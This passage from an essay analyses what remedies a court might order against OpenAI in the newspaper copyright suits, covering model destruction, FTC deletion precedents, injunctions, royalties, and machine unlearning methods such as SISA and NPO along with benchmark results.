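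His argument has limits that help the publishers. He accepts that infringement across huge portions of the training data might justify deletion, and although one newspaper's share may be tiny, book authors and other publishers are suing in the same proceeding. He also thinks a court should be harsher on a company that knew it was breaking the law. He compares an infringing model to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive, and the builder did not know about it. They are less forgiving of a builder who knew, so the evidence of willfulness could affect the choice of remedy as well as the size of the award.

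As for the public interest, OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models. Journalists at The Times are among them, and the paper's internal tool ChatExplorer runs on the models. Lee and colleagues also raise a free speech problem, because shutting down a model prevents all the lawful writing people would have done with it.

In a statement of September 1, 2026, the Justice Department warned that a broad duty to license training data would threaten American innovation, competition and national security, according to Sag (2026) in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. This argument concerns whether training is fair use, not what Stein should order if he decides that it was not. OpenAI could still reuse the argument at the remedy stage, where it would be stronger, since losing a model would presumably do more damage to the country than paying for one.

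PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the publishers want Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". They point out that the department filed it before the parties had presented their evidence, and they argue that licenses already exist and cost little compared with what AI companies spend. This is a sensible answer on fair use, but it is awkward for a party that wants models destroyed, because if licenses are cheap and available, a court could make OpenAI pay for one instead.

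The Times was once on the other side of this argument. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), freelance writers sued The Times, Newsday and others for putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that a loss would leave gaps in the historical record. The Supreme Court ruled for the writers but left the remedy to the trial court. It said that an injunction did not have to follow and that the two sides could agree on payment, with help from the courts or Congress if needed. *Tasini* did not involve a demand to destroy anything like a model, but it shows that the Court was comfortable with large-scale infringement ending in payment, and OpenAI can cite it against both The Times and Newsday.

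João Marinotti, a law professor at Indiana University, is more confident than most that no court will order ChatGPT destroyed. In an article on Local News Matters, he calls such an order "extremely unlikely" because, he writes, courts can order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and no other remedy would stop the infringement. Neither condition is in the text of section 503(b), and the first is hard to reconcile with the decisions about computers. But a judge applying *eBay* would probably consider both.

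### Models that companies have had to delete

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. It started with Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data deceptively and used it to target advertisements. It later required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures, and Weight Watchers to delete anything developed from children's data. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they build with it.

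These orders show that deletion is workable, but they are weak precedents for The Times. The FTC acts under its own statute against unfair and deceptive practices and does not have to prove irreparable injury. Its privacy cases almost always end in settlements, and Cambridge Analytica, which had gone bankrupt, did not contest the order against it. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether the FTC has the power to order deletion.

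The early orders also concerned specialized models that probably owed most of their value to the unlawful data. The FTC has sometimes been more lenient. It excused Ring, a maker of home cameras, from any deletion that was technically infeasible. It let Amazon keep voice models trained on children's recordings and restricted only Amazon's future use of such recordings.

### Retired models and their successors

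Most of the objections to destruction are much weaker if OpenAI has already retired the model, because no customers depend on it and OpenAI would lose little by deleting it. The order would also achieve less, but it would still prevent OpenAI from using the old model to help build new ones, for example by having it write training text. A retired model is probably the most plausible candidate for literal destruction, though Stein might have to wait until nobody needed it as evidence in another suit.

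Section 503(b) applies to copies that the court has found to be infringing and to the equipment for making them, so a judgment about GPT-4 would not by itself cover GPT-5, even if both were trained on the same articles. Stein has paused Ziff Davis's claims about GPT-5. If OpenAI trained a new model on text that GPT-4 wrote, without using the articles again, section 503(b) probably would not cover it unless people could get the articles out of that model too. The FTC's usual wording might well cover it, because that wording includes anything a company developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. For future models, deleting the articles from the training sets and forbidding OpenAI to collect them again may therefore matter more than destroying GPT-4.

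### Milder orders

Under Second Circuit law, an injunction should be no broader than necessary to cure the harm, so Stein would have to consider alternatives to destruction. Section 503(b) would technically let him give a model to The Times, but that makes little sense when so many other copyright owners claim a part in it.

A judge could forbid OpenAI to produce infringing output and let the company decide how to comply. Lee and colleagues point out that breaking an injunction has swifter and more severe consequences than infringing a copyright, so the order would do more than repeat the law. The usual method is an output filter, which blocks protected text before the user sees it, but filters are imperfect. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, offers one that compares about 150 characters of its suggestions with public code, so a shorter match would get through. OpenAI could also train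 a model further so that it avoids certain outputs, or try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of the articles from the model. With any of these methods, the judge would have to decide how many failures to tolerate.

An ongoing royalty would let OpenAI keep its models and pay for their continued use. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time a model produces something close enough to a protected work. The court would have to say how close, and a threshold of 80% or 90% identical text would be somewhat arbitrary. The court could also set the fee above the market rate, which would give OpenAI a reason to reduce regurgitation without a judge supervising its engineers. A flat annual fee would be simpler but would remove that incentive. If regurgitation is as rare as OpenAI says, a fee per output would bring the publishers almost nothing.

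Finally, Stein could order OpenAI to stop using a model but delay when the order takes effect. Courts have done this in patent cases. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2008), a federal appeals court approved an injunction that let Qualcomm keep selling some infringing chips until January 2009 if it paid a royalty. A similar delay would give OpenAI time to license the articles, retrain without them, or show that it could remove them from the model another way.

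## Machine unlearning as an alternative to destruction

Because The Times's articles were such a small part of GPT-4's training data, a judge might prefer to have OpenAI remove the articles from the model instead of destroying it. That is the aim of machine unlearning, but as of mid-2026 computer scientists had not found a way to do it cheaply and reliably to an existing model.

Each adjustment in training builds on all the earlier ones, so an article's effect on the parameters is mixed with the effects of everything else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can find and delete a single item in a model's parameters the way one deletes a record from a database.

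### What people mean by unlearning

People use "machine unlearning" to mean at least three things. OpenAI could delete the articles from its training set and train a new model from scratch, which is exact unlearning. It could train the existing model further, so that it behaves more as if it had never seen the articles, which is approximate unlearning. Or it could filter the model's output. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling a filter unlearning, because the model itself doesn't change.

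Each method addresses different wrongs:

| Method | Articles stored in the training set | Memorized text in the model | Infringing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the articles | Removed | Removed, unless copies remain elsewhere in the data | Much less likely |
| Approximate unlearning | Still there | Reduced, or perhaps only hidden | Less likely |
| Output filter | Still there | Still there | Blocked if the filter recognizes it |

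None of these methods undoes the copying OpenAI has already done, so the publishers would still need damages for that. Approximate unlearning and filters also require the articles, because the usual unlearning methods train the model on the text they are meant to remove, and filters use the text to identify what to block. If Judge Stein ordered OpenAI to delete every stored article immediately, he could make it harder for the company to use either method.

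Yoon and colleagues formally define exact and approximate unlearning. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training from scratch on the original data without the articles. The definition refers to probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different parameters. Unlearning is approximate if the models and their probabilities differ from those of retraining by no more than some tolerance. In a lawsuit, the judge would have to choose how to measure the difference and how much of it to allow.

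### Exact removal

OpenAI has newer models than GPT-4 and would probably rather abandon it than pay to train it again. An order to retrain an old model could therefore have much the same effect as an order to destroy it.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". It works like this:

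1. The developer splits the training data into shards, and puts each item in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between the models.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves the model before each new slice.
4. To get an answer, it runs all the models and combines their results, for example by majority vote.

To remove an article, the developer deletes it from its shard, restores the version of that shard's model saved before training reached the article's slice, and retrains from there. The other models were not trained on the article, so they can stay as they are.

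If OpenAI had split its training data into 20 equal shards and put all of The Times's articles in one, removing them would mean repeating a twentieth of the training, ignoring slices for simplicity. The articles would easily fit, since their six billion tokens are about 1% of a twentieth of GPT-4's reported training data. But if OpenAI had scattered the articles across the shards at random, removing *K* of them would mean repeating, on average, about 1 − (19/20)ᴷ of the training. That is 5% for one article, 40% for ten and 95% for sixty. The Times is suing over six million, so OpenAI would have to retrain everything.

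SISA therefore saves the developer money only if it guessed in advance who might ask for removal. It can also make the model worse, because each part learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removal was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for shopping records and 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by about 19 points, even though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. A chatbot built this way would have to run 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, for every word it wrote.

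### Approximate removal

The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce a passage. Its adjustments don't weaken as the passage becomes less likely, and they can ruin the model.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is a gentler version. For each passage in the articles, let *r* be the probability that the altered model gives to the passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

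L = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + rᵝ)

At the start the two models are identical, so *r* is 1. As the passage becomes less probable, *r* falls toward zero and L falls with it. β controls how far the altered model may move from the original, and researchers often set it to 0.1. NPO's updates are at first exactly as strong as those of gradient ascent, but they weaken as *r* falls. Once a passage is ten billion times less probable than before, which is not extreme for a long passage, they are less than a fifth as strong. Developers usually add a second term to the objective to preserve the model's performance on text they want to keep.

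### How well it works

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria reflect the interests of the text's owners, who want the model to stop reproducing the text, stop answering questions about it, and show no statistical sign of having trained on it. The other three reflect the interests of the developer, who wants the model to keep its other knowledge, cope with large removals, and cope with repeated ones.

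For the news test, the researchers further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BBC articles published after its release. They then tried to remove some of those articles, about 0.8 million tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model only on the articles they meant to keep. They tested eight methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with each of two safeguards for the remaining knowledge, plus two methods that use a copy of the model deliberately overtrained on the unwanted text. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

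| Model | Reproducing the removed articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about the kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, with further training on the kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changing answers about the kept articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

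NPO alone looks perfect in the first two columns only because it wrecked the model. A score of zero is the wrong target, since even the retrained model, which was trained without the removed articles, scored 20.8. Its continuations of those articles still overlapped with the real text, as any two news stories on the same subject might.

The version of NPO with further training on the kept articles performs better by copyright standards than by those of the MUSE benchmark. It almost stopped reproducing the removed articles. It could still answer questions about them, which counts as a failure in MUSE, but copyright does not protect facts. Its main drawback was that its score on the kept articles fell by about a quarter. Only one of the eight methods avoided leaving clear statistical signs of the removed text, though that matters more for medical records than for newspapers.

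The amount of text to be removed is a more serious problem. The model's other knowledge suffered the most damage when the researchers increased the removal to 3.3 million tokens, and The Times's articles would come to roughly 1,800 times that amount. The test was also easier than the real task in one way, because the model had learned the BBC articles in a short final round of training, whereas OpenAI may have mixed The Times's articles in with the rest of its training data.

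Later tests have also found weaknesses in these methods. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used gradient ascent and NPO to remove single Wikipedia articles and found that the model lost facts from related articles about as fast as it lost the target. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that a model can pass the standard tests and still reproduce material derived from the removed work, such as fan fiction. The equivalent for a newspaper might be another site's close rewrite of its story.

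Removed text can also come back. Yoon and colleagues review experiments in which researchers recovered it by rewording the question, by training the model a little more, or by compressing the model (storing its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run). In Ghosal and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books, further training on part of the text undid NPO within ten steps. The model relearned the text much faster than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that much of the text was still there. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses the MUSE news articles to test a possible fix for the compression problem. For now, a model that passed a court's test might fail it after a routine update.

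### Whether approximate removal is good enough

Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfectly removing material from a model's training data would not guarantee that nothing like it appears in the output. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still generate images very like Mickey Mouse because the training pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, even if OpenAI deleted every page it took from The Times's website, a retrained model might still reproduce a passage that many other sites had quoted.

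A model that never outputs an article may still contain it. No program can reliably decide which outputs infringe, because courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which is a matter of judgment. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing passage would also block lawful quotations.

The best reply is that a court does not need unlearning to be perfect. Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve the word "unlearning" for something stricter, concede that withholding the text is often enough when the aim is only to control output. Bogen and colleagues themselves suggest that judges might ask for reasonable best efforts and not seek massive fines if a model still produces something close to the removed text. Several of them worked at Microsoft, a defendant in these suits, and two lead authors have since joined OpenAI. The publishers would surely mention these ties,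 though they don't make the suggestion wrong.

The strength of this reply depends on what Stein finds unlawful. If he decides that training was fair use but some of the output was not, approximate unlearning and a filter would deal with most of what remained. If he decides that the model itself is an infringing copy, any hidden text that someone could still extract would be a problem. If he finds the training unlawful, the publishers could also object that a method that only suppresses the articles' wording would let OpenAI keep any general improvement the articles made to the model's writing.

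### Models built for removal

Developers can avoid much of this if they plan for removal before training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that keeps different owners' data in separate modules. Ai2 first trained a shared model on public text, then trained a module on each of seven other collections, including news, while keeping the shared part fixed. A component called a router chooses which modules to use for each token. Removing the news module removes that collection's influence without retraining.

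When Shi and colleagues did this, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. The loss might be tolerable, since their shared model, built without news, scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system. However, a program did the scoring, and good marks for style are weak evidence that the stories were accurate.

A developer could manage one module per publisher, but not one per article. Ghosal and colleagues instead assign each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, alongside other neurons that all articles share. Details found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's assigned neurons, which the developer can switch off. They trained such a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, roughly as many as The Times is suing over. Switching off an article's neurons had nearly the same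 effect as retraining without the article, and the model retained facts that also appeared elsewhere. However, the model has only 1 billion parameters, and the developer must decide before training what it might later need to remove.

Neither design helps with GPT-4. As Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can add this kind of structure to a model after ordinary training. A court could require something similar for future models, but the publishers might well prefer that OpenAI leave their articles out of the training data.

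### What an order would have to specify

The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ask for destruction in their complaints, not unlearning, and Judge Stein has not yet reached the question of remedies. Ziff Davis comes closest to asking for unlearning, because it would exempt models that have "fully and permanently deleted" its works, but no approximate unlearning method tested so far could meet that standard.

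To order unlearning, Stein would first have to specify which works it covered. A list of web addresses would miss copies on other sites, so the order should identify articles by their text. It should also specify how to treat lawful quotations in other people's work, since deleting every page that quotes The Times would remove far more than the paper owns.

The test should compare the altered model with one trained without the articles. Retraining GPT-4 for the comparison would defeat the purpose, but Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller model trained both with and without the articles. The publishers' experts could reuse the millions of prompts they have already written to extract text. They would need to switch off any filter and repeat the test after compression and further training. The altered model could pass if it reproduces long passages no more often than the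 comparison model does, within a stated margin.

OpenAI should not judge whether its own unlearning worked, especially when the publishers accuse it of destroying evidence. A federal judge can appoint a special master, an outside expert who reports to the court and who would need access to the model and the training data. The deadline should leave time to alter and test the model before OpenAI deletes its stored articles, and the special master could keep a copy of them for later tests. The judge would also have to specify what happens if the model fails. Taking it offline until it passes would give OpenAI a strong reason to complete the unlearning or buy a license.
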